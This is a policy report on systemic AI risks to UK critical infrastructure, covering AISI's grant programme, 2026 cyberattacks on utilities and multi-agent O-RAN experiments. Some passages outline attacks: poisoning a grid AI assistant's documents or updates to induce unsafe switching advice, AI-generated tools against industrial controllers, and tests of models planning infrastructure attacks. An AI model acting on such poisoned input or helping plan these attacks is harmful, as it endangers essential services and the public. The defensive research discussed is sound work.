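# Protecting critical national infrastructure from the systemic risks of widespread AI use

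## What did the UK ask researchers to protect, and from what?

Critical national infrastructure (CNI) consists of the facilities, systems and networks whose loss would seriously harm essential services, the economy or national security. It includes power grids, waterworks, telephone networks, payment systems and hospitals. The organisations that run them are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, inspect equipment and control machinery, and many buy it from the same few suppliers. If a supplier's system gives wrong answers, is attacked or goes offline, many operators may be affected at once. In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, offered to fund research on this and related problems. It has been called the AI Security Institute since 14 February 2025.

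### Critical infrastructure and systemic risk

The government's official definition of CNI, given on the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) *Contact Us* page, covers assets, facilities, systems, networks and processes, together with the essential workers who operate them. Any of these counts as critical if its loss or compromise could do major damage to essential services, or could significantly affect national security, national defence or the functioning of the state. The inclusion of workers matters for AI because a control room whose staff no longer know how to work without a software tool has lost part of the infrastructure, even if all its machines still run.

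NPSA's list, last updated in January 2025, names chemicals, civil nuclear, communications, data centres, defence, emergency services, energy, finance, food, government, health, space, transport and water. These are 14 sectors, although NPSA introduces them as 13. Parallel Parliament's *Departmental Responsibilities* (2025) reproduces an April 2025 reply in which Baroness Anderson, answering for the Cabinet Office, also said 13. Out-Law's *Value of data centres to UK economy highlighted by government action* counts data centres as the fourteenth. The UK government gave data centres CNI status on 12 September 2024, its first such designation in almost a decade. This addition matters here because the AI models that other sectors rent run in data centres.

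Each sector has a lead government department, which decides what in that sector is critical and is responsible for the sector's resilience. The Cabinet Office sets policy across all sectors. A weakness that energy companies, water companies and banks share therefore falls under several departments.

Much of this infrastructure depends on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes such as pumps, valves and power lines. Mistakes in these systems are harder to undo than mistakes in office computing because they have physical effects, such as water released when a valve opens at the wrong moment. A government-commissioned report, summarised by MLex (2025), found that the UK's operational technology faces growing cyber risks because the systems are ageing, more of them are connected to other networks, and too few people have the skills to look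 after them.

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system of connected organisations fails, rather than one part of it. This can happen through common-mode failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a component or a weakness. A family whose phones all use the same network loses service on every phone when that network goes down, though no phone has affected any other. The global IT outage of July 2024 was also a common-mode failure, in which a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), lessons from that outage informed a new entry in the register, "digital resilience failure".

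A cascade is a failure in one system that causes failures in others that depend on it. If the power goes off in a block of flats, the electric pump stops and the top floors lose their water. A fire at London's North Hyde substation caused a cascade in March 2025. Building's *How government is seeking to reduce risk to critical national infrastructure* reports that the fire cut or disrupted power to more than 70,000 customers, including Heathrow Airport, a hospital, road and rail systems and three data centres. Heathrow had to close, and the knock-on effects lasted for days. The government's guide rates a national power outage as unlikely but catastrophic, because it could set off a "domino effect" in water, communications and transport.

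The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A second supplier helps against common-mode failure if it does not share the first one's weakness, but it does not help an operator that has lost its electricity supply. The two kinds of failure can also combine when a shared fault stops several operators at once and the services that rely on them then fail too.

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, covers acute risks, which are discrete events that require an emergency response. The accompanying guide lists AI, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, as a chronic risk, meaning a slow pressure that weakens the economy or national security over years. Officials responsible for each acute risk must show how AI interacts with it or makes it worse. This approach makes sense for a technology used nearly everywhere, but a sudden failure of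 one widely used AI service would itself be an acute event.

### Where AI already works

Some uses of AI in infrastructure are well established. Banks use machine learning to flag card payments that look fraudulent, and telecoms companies use it to spot network faults and manage traffic. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, AISI's list of suggestions for applicants, describes early adoption of AI in food, water and energy, where it is used to predict climate for planning, manage flows in real time, and maintain infrastructure with drones. It also mentions traffic prediction and AI assistants for police call handlers.

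*Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed catalogue for industry. It lists 247 uses of AI across 14 sectors, gathered for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's regulator of workplace health and safety. Of these, 150 came from an anonymous online survey that HSE ran from August to November 2024, mainly through LinkedIn, and HSE staff added the rest from their own knowledge and contacts. The team excluded another 47 entries that were invalid, duplicates or wish lists. The remaining entries should be real uses, although the classification also has a category for pilots and experiments. The evidence is still self-reported. Respondents chose to take part and described their systems in their own words, and HSE could not ask anonymous respondents for more details.

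Health and safety management made up 25.9% of the uses, control of plant or equipment 21.0%, the monitoring of workers and workplaces 16.2%, and maintenance systems 3.6%. A third of the uses fitted none of these headings. Under a finer classification, the most common use was drafting safety documents such as risk assessments, at about a quarter of the total. Much industrial AI is therefore used for paperwork, where an error does harm only if somebody acts on it. Respondents also reported uses much closer to the machinery, such as AI that dynamically sets limits on how full a vessel may get and monitors it for excess pressure, recommends when to service equipment based on sensor data, or warns workers when they should not operate a pipeline under maintenance.

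These shares don't measure how far AI has spread through essential services, because each entry counts once, whether it concerns one forklift or an entire company. Most entries came from logistics and transport, construction and manufacturing. HSE's sectors include utilities, gas and pipelines, and offshore energy, but not banking or telecoms. The catalogue shows that industry already trusts AI with physical equipment, but not how much of the grid or the water supply depends on it.

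Respondents did not know what type of AI they had for between 6% and 11% of uses in the broad categories, and for 23.5% of computer vision uses. Chambers and colleagues suspect that many buyers acquire AI inside a finished product, such as a camera system, without realising what it contains. This smaller finding may matter more than the main percentages, because operators who do not know what AI they have can hardly tell whether they share a model, or a flaw, with others.

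### From the Fast Grants to the Systemic AI Safety Grants

Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, announced the funding at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024. According to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, the programme would receive up to £8.5 million and be led by Shahar Avin, an AI safety researcher, and Christopher Summerfield, AISI's research director. AISI's partners were UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, and the Alan Turing Institute. The UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) explains the programme's reasoning. AISI had until then concentrated on how AI models could be misused or cause harm by accident, but the danger to society also depends on the systems and infrastructure around the models.

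The call included infrastructure from the beginning. ResearchConnect's *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon*, a bulletin for applicants, lists three types of research that AISI wanted. One was targeted work to protect critical infrastructure, such as shielding energy or healthcare systems from an AI-enabled cyber attack. In November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, warned in *Cyber chief* that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

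Researchers could apply to the programme, now called the Systemic AI Safety Grants, from 15 October to 26 November 2024. Peter Kyle had by then replaced Donelan after a general election. According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the first phase was worth £4 million, enough for around 20 projects of up to £200,000 each, with the rest of the £8.5 million to follow in later phases. C2D3's *AI Safety Institute*, a notice to researchers at Cambridge, lists the grant length as 12 months. A grant of that size pays for a small team for a year, which suits a study or a prototype better than a trial on a working power network.

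The AI Safety Institute (AISI) set goals that matched the budget. *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, its answers to applicants' questions, lists the main criteria for the first phase's success as identifying promising directions for larger grants and building a shared understanding of the field. AISI later selected 20 projects.

Protecting infrastructure was one part of a deliberately broad call that also covered education, the media, the law and the labour market. Six of the ten sector headings in AISI's list of examples correspond to parts of the CNI list: health; finance; emergency services; transport; food, water and energy; and communications and operational technology.

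### The line between models and systems

AISI would not fund work on the AI models themselves. It gave the example of AI-generated misinformation. Training a model to produce more factual output would be model-focused and out of scope, but studying how people can come to trust legitimate digital content, even while AI output remains unreliable, would be systems-focused and in scope. For a water company, the scope would presumably include work to ensure that the control room can keep the reservoirs full when a demand forecast is badly wrong, but not work to make the forecast more accurate.

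When the AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the programme, it explained that its existing evaluations test, for example, whether a model can help someone carry out a cyber attack, whereas systemic safety work looks at how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to such an attack and how to make it less so. The case for systemic safety work is that defenders cannot count on every model being safe. An attacker may use a model that AISI has never tested, and a well-tested model can still fail in a setting its makers did not foresee.

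In practice, the line between a model and its surroundings is less clear. For finance, AISI suggested better methods to "assure" AI tools, meaning to establish that they work as they should, which seems hard to do without examining the model. It also suggested a kind of circuit breaker, an algorithm that would cut off a system in trouble. Whether that belongs to the model or to its surroundings depends largely on where an engineer puts it.

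AISI wanted research on risks likely to arise within two to five years of the call's opening, or between late 2026 and late 2029. It was less interested in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer to develop. Applicants could assume that more of the economy would adopt AI, that models would become able to act on a user's behalf, and that models would interact with one another more often. A short horizon keeps research close to systems that operators can buy, but a year-long project on a risk two years away leaves little time to turn its findings into working protection.

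### The questions AISI posed

For food, water and energy, AISI was concerned that AI might encourage centralisation. If fewer organisations controlled more of production and supply, a failure or a deliberate disruption would do more damage. AISI asked how to monitor and reduce that risk. It also asked how the structure of the AI market affects systemic risk across all sectors. This is the problem of concentration, in which many operators depend on a few suppliers of AI models or cloud computing.

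On communications, information technology and operational technology, the list is almost entirely about attacks. AI could find and exploit weaknesses in digital and physical infrastructure, and could enable more people to carry out large cyber attacks. AISI proposed research on defensive AI, such as automated detection and response, that would use what defenders know about their own networks and attackers do not. This heading omits the possibility that an AI system inside a control network might fail without any attacker, even though HSE's respondents were already reporting AI in process control.

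AISI asked a wider set of questions about finance. It worried that AI tools and AI agents (systems that take actions through software tools with limited supervision) could worsen collusion, unfair pricing and insider trading, possibly without any human intending it. It also feared that poorly understood tools could lead to large-scale coordinated failures. It suggested that researchers could simulate such failures in advance or monitor markets in real time. It also saw a possible role for insurers. If they could price AI risks, their customers would have a reason to reduce them.

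The most practical questions for operators concerned reliance. AISI used "over-reliance" to cover both many users or infrastructure companies acting on incorrect AI output and AI suddenly becoming unavailable when nobody is ready, even though its output may have been good. Greater accuracy helps with the first problem but may worsen the second, since people have less reason to practise working without a tool that is nearly always right. AISI therefore asked how much reliance is acceptable, given how critical the task is and how easily the operator could replace the model. It also asked what failsafe mechanisms and contingency plans for AI failure should look like in each setting.

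AISI noted that systemic under-reliance could also occur, but said little about it. Some of Chambers and colleagues' respondents reported that employees distrust AI systems, particularly if they think the technology is replacing human oversight. Others named alert fatigue as a risk, because operators who get too many warnings may start to ignore the ones that matter. A grid engineer who dismisses a correct warning of an overload can cause the same blackout as one who follows a wrong instruction, so advice to trust AI less would not be enough. Operators need some way to tell, at the time, which AI outputs to believe.

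## How can AI failures and AI-enabled attacks spread through infrastructure?

In an invented example, ten water companies each use AI to decide when to run their pumps, and each has a 1% chance a day of an outage caused by its AI. Neighbours can cover for one or two failed companies with tankers and spare engineers, but not for three. How often three or more fail on the same day depends on how much the companies share.

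### How a shared model changes the odds

Suppose first that the companies' outages are independent, so that a failure at one makes a failure at another no more likely. The chance that none fails is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4382%. The chance that exactly one fails is 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or 9.1352%. The chance that exactly two fail is 45 × 0.01² × 0.99⁸, or 0.4152%, because there are 45 possible pairs. That leaves a 0.0114% chance that three or more fail on the same day, or about one day in 8,800 (24 years).

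Now suppose that all ten companies use the same AI model, and that a tenth of each one's risk comes from it. The model has a 0.1% chance of failing on any day, and takes down all ten companies when it does. Each company also has a 0.9% chance of failing for reasons of its own, so its total risk is still about 1% (1 − 0.999 × 0.991). The separate failures would bring down three or more companies on about 0.0083% of days. Adding the shared failures raises that to about 0.108% of days, which is 1 day in 920, or once every two and a half years.

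| Share of each company's risk that comes from the shared model | Three or more fail together | All ten fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 day in 8,800 | 1 day in 100 billion billion |
| One hundredth | 1 day in 4,750 | 1 day in 10,000 |
| One tenth | 1 day in 920 | 1 day in 1,000 |

In every row, the group has about one company outage every ten days, but sharing a model bunches some of them together. A regulator who examined each company's record separately would see nothing unusual. To spot the danger, someone has to know which companies use the same model, and the HSE catalogue suggests that many buyers of AI could not say.

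The example is harsher than reality in assuming that a fault in the model stops every company at once. In practice, some companies might run an older version, use the model only for minor tasks, or have another way to run their pumps.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the UK financial system as a whole, noted in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that financial firms tend to buy AI services from outside their own sector. A disruption at one widely used provider could threaten the whole system, especially if its customers cannot switch quickly to another.

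The committee was also concerned about correlated behaviour, which can do damage even when every system is running normally. Firms that use similar models or data may misjudge the same risk, so that many lend too cheaply to the same kind of borrower. Trading models may take similar positions and then all sell when prices fall, pushing prices down further. Adding suppliers would not necessarily help, since ten banks with ten suppliers could still make the same mistake if their models had learned from the same data. The committee was describing what could happen as AI takes on more financial decisions, not a crisis that had already occurred.

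### From a wrong recommendation to a strained grid

A cascade can start with a single operator. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 226 sources from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes how one might begin in an electricity grid. In this scenario, the transmission network's operator buys an AI assistant to help staff sort incidents, plan maintenance and make operating decisions. The assistant looks up engineering manuals, incident records, notes on the grid's layout and notices from suppliers.

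An attacker corrupts one of these sources, or an update to the model. Later, when the grid is under strain, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks reasonable. The operator is short of time, tired from constant alarms and missing some of the facts, and accepts the advice because it appears to follow procedure. Even if the action breaks nothing directly, it can put more stress on neighbouring systems by changing protection settings, which determine when equipment disconnects itself, or assumptions about how much power each plant should supply. Meanwhile, other software reuses the same wrong information, which delays containment and complicates recovery.

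The operator in this scenario has full authority to refuse but lacks the time and information to see why refusal is necessary. Thapa and colleagues describe this as a gap between nominal and effective control. The gap widens if AI systems act faster than people can check them. Even without an attacker, an out-of-date manual could lead the assistant to give the same bad advice.

Thapa and colleagues use the scenario to explain five dimensions of risk. The last column of the table shows how many of their sources deal with each dimension, and some sources count towards more than one.

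| Dimension | What it covers | In the grid scenario | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | New abilities that AI gives to attackers and defenders | AI helps the attacker prepare and aim the deception | 157 |
| Infiltration pathways | Ways into a system through its data, models and suppliers | The attacker corrupts a document or an update | 65 |
| Cross-system propagation | The spread of failures between connected systems | Neighbouring systems come under stress and other tools reuse the error | 23 |
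| Control authority | Who or what really determines the outcome | A hurried operator accepts bad advice | 40 |
| Response capacity | The ability to detect a failure, contain it and recover | Diagnosis is slow, and nobody is sure whether the supplier or the operator should act | 35 |

Cross-system propagation is the dimension that matters most for systemic risk, but it has the fewest sources. Thapa and colleagues describe the evidence on it as sparse, because cascades that involve AI are difficult to observe and validate. They also caution that their counts reflect what researchers have published, not how often each problem occurs. The UK grants helped to fund experiments with AI agents in telecoms, which are of particular interest because the evidence is so sparse.

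The review proposes ways AI could make cascades worse. A physical failure may take hours to spread, which gives operators time to respond, whereas linked AI systems could pass on an error almost at once. AI systems that protect equipment might also react to one another and amplify a disturbance instead of damping it. These mechanisms are plausible, but blackouts spread through power grids long before anyone used AI to run them, and nobody has yet measured how much AI adds.

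AI also depends on infrastructure. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, point out that it needs data centres, power and water to run them, and telecoms to carry information. A grid operator whose AI runs in a distant data centre could therefore lose access to it during a blackout, when the AI is supposed to help restore power. Backup generators reduce this risk for the data centre, but the operator also needs a working connection to it. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to gradually displace human labour, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to step in if the AI fails.

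### Attacks on utilities in 2026

Attackers disrupted several utilities in 2026, and some attackers used AI. However, the best evidence of disruption and the best evidence of AI use come from different incidents.

The most serious disruption affected water supplies in the United States. From 27 July, utilities in at least seven states reported attacks on programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that monitor or operate equipment such as pumps. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a joint warning from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, reports that some victims lost the ability to monitor or control their equipment. The effects included flooding and a loss of pressure, which can allow untreated groundwater to seep into pipes. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple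 states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that some utilities switched to manual operation and told customers to boil their water.

By early August, the cyberattacks on water systems had reached at least 12 US states, although ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) reported no widespread disruption to water supply or treatment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later said that more than 100 water systems were targeted in July, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. Officials suspected a link to Iran-backed hackers, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026), but the attribution remained uncertain.

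The FBI and EPA warning describes a shared weakness like the one in the ten-company example. Several victims had similar network set-ups from outside contractors, which may have allowed attackers to repeat a successful attack on the contractors' other customers. The harm also depended on what each controller did and on whether the utility could switch to manual operation. The warning does not mention AI, so it provides no evidence that AI caused or assisted this disruption.

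On 19 August, five US agencies issued another warning, this time with evidence of AI use. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) reported that attackers were using AI-generated tools against controllers in the energy, water, chemical, food and manufacturing sectors. The agencies reported no resulting outage, but thought the attackers were probably scouting their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. They also warned that owners who rely on outside contractors may not realise their controllers are exposed.

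The same attackers may have used AI to disrupt the water systems, but this is only a suspicion. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) connects the two campaigns, saying that the device in the August warning played a key role in the water attacks. At the end of July, however, the FBI had seen the water attacks only on controllers from another manufacturer, Rockwell Automation. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that federal agencies said in July that Iran-affiliated hackers were targeting several makes, including Siemens and Rockwell. It adds that the August warning did not attribute the activity to anyone.

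Around the same time, Iran-backed hackers broke into a UK power plant and prompted a four-day shutdown that did not affect the wider electricity supply, according to a Telegraph report cited by Sabin. A security executive told Sabin, with medium confidence, that the same group was behind the British and American attacks. The type of plant and the devices involved remained unknown, and Sabin reported no specific evidence that the attackers had used AI in the British attack.

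On 5 December, the FBI described the use of AI in attacks as widespread, warning that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns across several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI did not identify the victims or the attackers. The FBI had already warned about ARTEX, an automated hacking tool that various groups had used since at least August against targets in finance, energy, healthcare, telecoms and other industries. According to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026), the FBI saw the tool as part of a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks". CISA also said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them at infrastructure organisations.

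The attackers used AI in these campaigns, but Skinner describes break-ins and stolen data and does not mention any loss of power or water. Experts told Sabin in August that AI had not fundamentally changed how hackers enter infrastructure systems, but had reduced the time, cost and expertise they need to exploit existing weaknesses. That could matter a great deal for systemic risk, because a small utility that was once not worth a specialist's time becomes a more attractive target when an attacker can reach many similar utilities cheaply.

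### Tests of attack planning

Tests of AI models help show what attackers may soon be able to do, although they would still need to take several more steps to turn a good plan into a power cut. Frenos, which sells security testing for operational technology, gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan an attack. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models produced successful plans in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. Among models with freely downloadable weights, the best foreign one succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the best American one in 5.2%.

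Frenos made 2,520 attempts to obtain complete plans, so the large differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But they are hard to interpret because Frenos did not name the models. A low score might mean that a model lacked the necessary skill, or that it often refused to help. Frenos also has a commercial interest in the threat, so independent tests would be useful. However, its researchers used a fairly simple set-up and thought that better tools would have improved the results.

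### The US outages of November 2026

The year's most visible failures may not have involved attackers. Technology failures disrupted US services every weekday from Thursday 12 to Tuesday 17 November. They included a nationwide halt to air travel, a Microsoft outage that affected email, and a temporary disruption to the National Security Agency's network (Chiacu, Alper and Stone, *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*, 2026). Banks also had problems. The 13 November order grounding aircraft was the longest of its kind since the attacks of 11 September 2001 (The Straits Times, *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’*, 2026).

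Senior officials told Congress on 18 November that they had seen no sign of the coordinated cyber attack many people suspected, and attributed the disruptions to routine maintenance and patching (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*). But according to Skinner, the Agriculture Department reported a cybersecurity incident affecting its systems, so the official explanation may not cover everything that went wrong in those weeks.

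*Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that officials at the same hearing attributed the outages to emerging AI capabilities, ageing infrastructure, and more patching and upgrades. This makes AI a suspected but unproven contributor. The outages may not share a cause, because a country has thousands of important computer systems and some will fail in the same week by chance.

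AI could plausibly contribute to outages through software patching. It helps people find software flaws faster, so companies have to install more fixes in less time, and any fix could go wrong, as CrowdStrike's update did. AI could therefore help cause an outage at an airline or bank even if the system that failed contained no AI, and a complete inventory of the operator's own AI would not reveal this risk.

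## What did the grants fund, and what have the projects found?

AISI received more than 300 applications for the Systemic AI Safety Grants and funded 20 of them. The clearest published results on infrastructure come from the University of Leeds, where researchers tested teams of AI agents that write control software for mobile networks.

### Twenty projects from 300 applications

The applications came from universities, businesses and non-profit organisations in the UK and abroad, according to *Strengthening AI resilience* by the AI Security Institute (AISI). Two parts of UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, led the assessment. More than 150 outside reviewers narrowed the applications to 82. Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, chaired a panel that judged these on merit and potential impact, and AISI made the final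 choice.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists its undated announcement of the awards under 3 April 2025 in its blog index. The UK government had planned to tell applicants by the end of January and award the first grants in February, about two months before the public announcement. Most of the 12-month projects should have finished by mid-2026.

| Area | What AISI funded |
|---|---|
| Telecoms | Cooperation among AI agents in networks (Leeds) |
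| Hazardous industry | Safe AI in high-hazard environments (HSE and Emlyn Square) |
| Maritime work | Skills for people who work with AI-controlled machines (King's College London, Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics) |
| Finance | An AI guide to investment strategies (Edinburgh) |
| Health | Oversight of language models in clinical use (Newton's Tree) |
| Transport | Risks of using synthetic data to develop self-driving vehicles (Coventry) |
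| Public order | AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents (Alan Turing Institute) |
| Computing | Confidential AI inference (Imperial); safety of AI agents that operate computers (Oxford) |
| Incidents | Investigating and learning from systemic AI failures (Nottingham) |
| Workplaces and public bodies | Ways for workplaces to counter systemic risks (Queen Mary); AI in the public sector (Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin) |
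| Behaviour of AI systems | Agents in games (Edinburgh); cooperation between generative agents (King's College London); AI and hard choices (Oxford) |
| Law and accountability | AI in judicial decisions (Ulster); resilience and accountability in AI (East Anglia and Sussex) |
| Information and privacy | Agents that check information (Oxford, McGill and Mila); smart wearables (Glasgow and Edinburgh); AI that works out where a photo was taken (Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology) |

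No project title mentions electricity or water supply, although AISI's list of suggested topics had a heading for food, water and energy. The HSE project and the maritime project at King's come closest to energy.

### AI agents that write software for mobile networks

A radio access network is the masts and other equipment that connect phones to the rest of a mobile network. In an open version, known as O-RAN, an operator can combine parts from different makers and run small programs on a shared controller. These programs can control how much radio capacity each user gets, or when a phone switches from one mast to another. The Leeds team built a group of AI agents to write these programs.

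The main concern in *Safety and Risk Pathways in Cooperative Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Nezami, Bano and colleagues, 2025) is miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal act on different information. One agent might reserve part of the radio spectrum based on local readings, while another follows a conflicting plan based on different readings. Calls could then drop without any attack on the network.

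Their system has five agents. A planner proposes several ways to solve a problem, and a coordinator negotiates with the planner and picks one. An allocator turns the plan into pseudocode, a step-by-step outline of a program, and a coder writes the program. An analyser then checks the result and can send it back for correction. The planner, allocator and coder look things up in different collections of documents, so they do not all start with the same information.

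The team also gave each agent a persona, a written description of its priorities and way of working. For example, one persona makes the planner creative, and another makes the allocator put fairness first. In the 2025 experiment each agent had two possible personas, giving 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team tried every combination on five questions about network management, with five successive runs in which the agents could draw on their earlier attempts. All the agents used GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model.

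The analyser's average score for the work rose from about 10 in the first run to between 46 and 48 in later ones, with a few combinations close to 100. Nezami and colleagues give a median of 1 and a lowest score of 5 for the first run, which cannot both be right, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. By the fifth run, the best three combinations averaged 60 to 63 and the worst 28 to 32.

For infrastructure, the results on stability matter more. The team measured how much the coder's output changed between runs, on a scale where 0 means practically no change. A coder with a "minimalist" persona produced both the least stable output (0.38) and the most stable (0.06), depending on the personas of the planner and allocator. No one could have predicted which by testing the coder alone.

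### How a change to one agent affected the others

*Decision-Theoretic Safety Assessment of Persona-Driven Multi-Agent Systems in O-RAN* (Nezami, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger version of the experiment that used GPT-4o mini, a newer but still small OpenAI model. Each of the five agents could have one of three personas, which gave 243 combinations (3⁵). The team tried each combination on two tasks, for a total of 486 evaluations.

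In the first task, the agents had to share out radio capacity using as little energy as possible while giving every user at least 5 megabits per second. Demand could be 20% above or below the forecast. In the second, they had to balance the load by moving users around the network, while keeping the number of moves low.

GPT-4o mini also acted as the judge. It scored each agent from 0 to 1 on every goal in its persona, and the average was the agent's goal score. For example, an allocator that scored 0.9 for speed and 0.6 for efficient use of spectrum would get 0.75. The judge separately scored how well the agents followed guidelines on language, consistency and ethics. Other measures covered code quality and how the agents' work changed over time.

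The allocator's average goal score fell from 0.78 on the energy task to 0.63 on load balancing, which required it to satisfy several aims at once. The planner and coder did about 3% better on the second task.

The team then compared each persona with a baseline in which every agent had its default persona. When the coordinator became a long-term "strategist", its overall score rose by 13.9 percentage points and the other agents' scores rose by an average of 4.3 points. When the allocator put efficiency first, its score rose by 11.3 points, but the others' fell by an average of 1.25 points and half of the system's components did worse. An operator who adjusted the allocator by looking only at the allocator's results would have chosen a setting that lowered the other agents' average score. Nezami and colleagues call these effects "cascading", though they are changes in scores, and most are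 small.

Three rounds of checking raised the code's overall quality score from 72.5 to 83.4, mostly because the score for formal guarantees, such as proper error handling, rose from 56.9 to 94. The score for how the code behaved when it ran stayed at about 59, so someone who looked only at the overall score could think a program was becoming more dependable when it ran no better than before.

The analyser was also unreliable in places, which is worrying because it is supposed to catch the others' mistakes. One version, meant to reject bad code quickly, scored exactly 0.50 on all three kinds of guideline. Nezami and colleagues conclude that it had stopped following its persona. The judge may instead have given the midpoint because it had no clear basis for a score.

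### From simulated agents to a live network

Experiments like these are an inexpensive way to find bad combinations of agents before anyone installs them. They also provide some evidence that testing agents individually can miss problems in the group. But they cannot show how often such agents would cause an outage, because the agents wrote plans and code and never controlled a live network. The team measured the quality of the plans and code, not dropped calls or lost coverage. Outages on a real network would also depend on broken equipment, sudden crowds and whether engineers stepped in.

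Some of the scores have little to do with safety. The creative planner had the worst result in 2026, a drop of 14.3 points, mainly because its score fell 32 points on guidelines that partly concern its style of language. Its code-related score rose by half a point, and creative planners were in some of the best teams in the 2025 experiment. The 2026 result is therefore not good evidence that creative planners endanger phone networks.

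A more serious problem is that the judge used the same model as the agents, so it may have overlooked the kinds of mistake they tend to make. That would be a common-mode failure inside the experiment. Because all the agents used the same model, the experiment could not show whether a mixture of models would be safer. The exact scores probably do not apply to the far stronger models available in December 2026. One agent's settings may still affect the others in those models, but researchers would have to test that again.

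Both Leeds papers acknowledge grant UKRI851, for work on AI-agent cooperation in telecoms, and a second research grant. The 2026 paper has co-authors from Ericsson, Amazon Web Services and the GSMA, which represents mobile operators. These links could help the team take the obvious next step of running a trial on a laboratory network with realistic traffic.

### Hazardous industry and offshore work

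HSE's science centre and its partner Emlyn Square received the award for SAFEHAZ (Safe Artificial Intelligence for High Hazard Environments). HSE reports that, with AISI's support, it has examined how AI interacts with process safety and systemic safety at sites where major accidents can happen, in research it calls "Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence in Process Safety Applications". Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases in industrial plants. HSE had earlier described an AISI-funded feasibility study on using AI in the supply chain for new net-zero technologies. Both descriptions probably refer to SAFEHAZ, since HSE led only one of the 20 projects.

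Neither description mentions electricity or water supply. Net-zero technologies could include power generation, but a study of their supply chain would not necessarily cover how the grid runs. HSE has given no findings, and there appears to be no public report, though guidance would be valuable to plants that already use AI in process control.

HSE's plans for 2026/27 include a project, ThinkSHARP, on how cognitive offloading (leaving mental work to a tool) affects people's performance in major-hazard and critical infrastructure industries. HSE does not describe ThinkSHARP as a continuation of SAFEHAZ, but it addresses the problem of over-reliance that AISI raised in its call.

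Caitlin Bentley's project at King's College London addresses the same problem at offshore wind farms, where underwater robots now carry out inspections while operators monitor them from shore. As AI takes over more of the controls, those operators will supervise several AI agents instead of doing the job themselves, and may lose the skills they need in an emergency. According to King's College London's *King's scientists receive government funding to enable smooth transition* (2025), Bentley is designing simulated challenges and training to keep experienced operators in practice.

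The team also hopes to make it easier for newcomers to qualify, and suggests the work might show that some jobs need less than the decades of training or experience now required. This could relieve a shortage of operators. It could also conflict with the project's first aim, because a newcomer who has only worked with AI may be less able to take over when it fails. The simulated challenges would be a good way to test whether newcomers can do so.

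King's also received an award for Yali Du's research on whether common AI models cooperate when they interact. Du gives the example of two driverless cars turning into the same road from opposite sides. If both keep giving way, they block the traffic, and if neither does, they crash. As in the Leeds experiments, each system might pass a test on its own but fail when it interacts with another.

### Incidents, confidential computing and finance

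Carl Macrae's project at the University of Nottingham is about how to investigate systemic AI incidents and learn from them. The US outages of November 2026 show why this is needed, because AI's role in them is unproven. No results from the project appear to be public.

Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi at Imperial College London received funding for C3Infer, a framework for "compartmentalized, confidential, and certified" AI inference, which means running a trained model to get an answer. Confidential computing runs the model inside a sealed area of a processor, which hides the data from the machine's owner. A grid operator could send sensitive network data to a model in somebody else's data centre with less risk of exposing it.

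There appears to be no public paper on C3Infer, but other work gives an idea of what is possible. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a private chat system that ran large models in this way with almost no loss of speed. It also describes a security flaw in a widely used shortcut that speeds up the encryption by reusing secret keys. Even if such systems become secure, they protect only the data, so an operator would still lose access to its AI if the data centre went offline.

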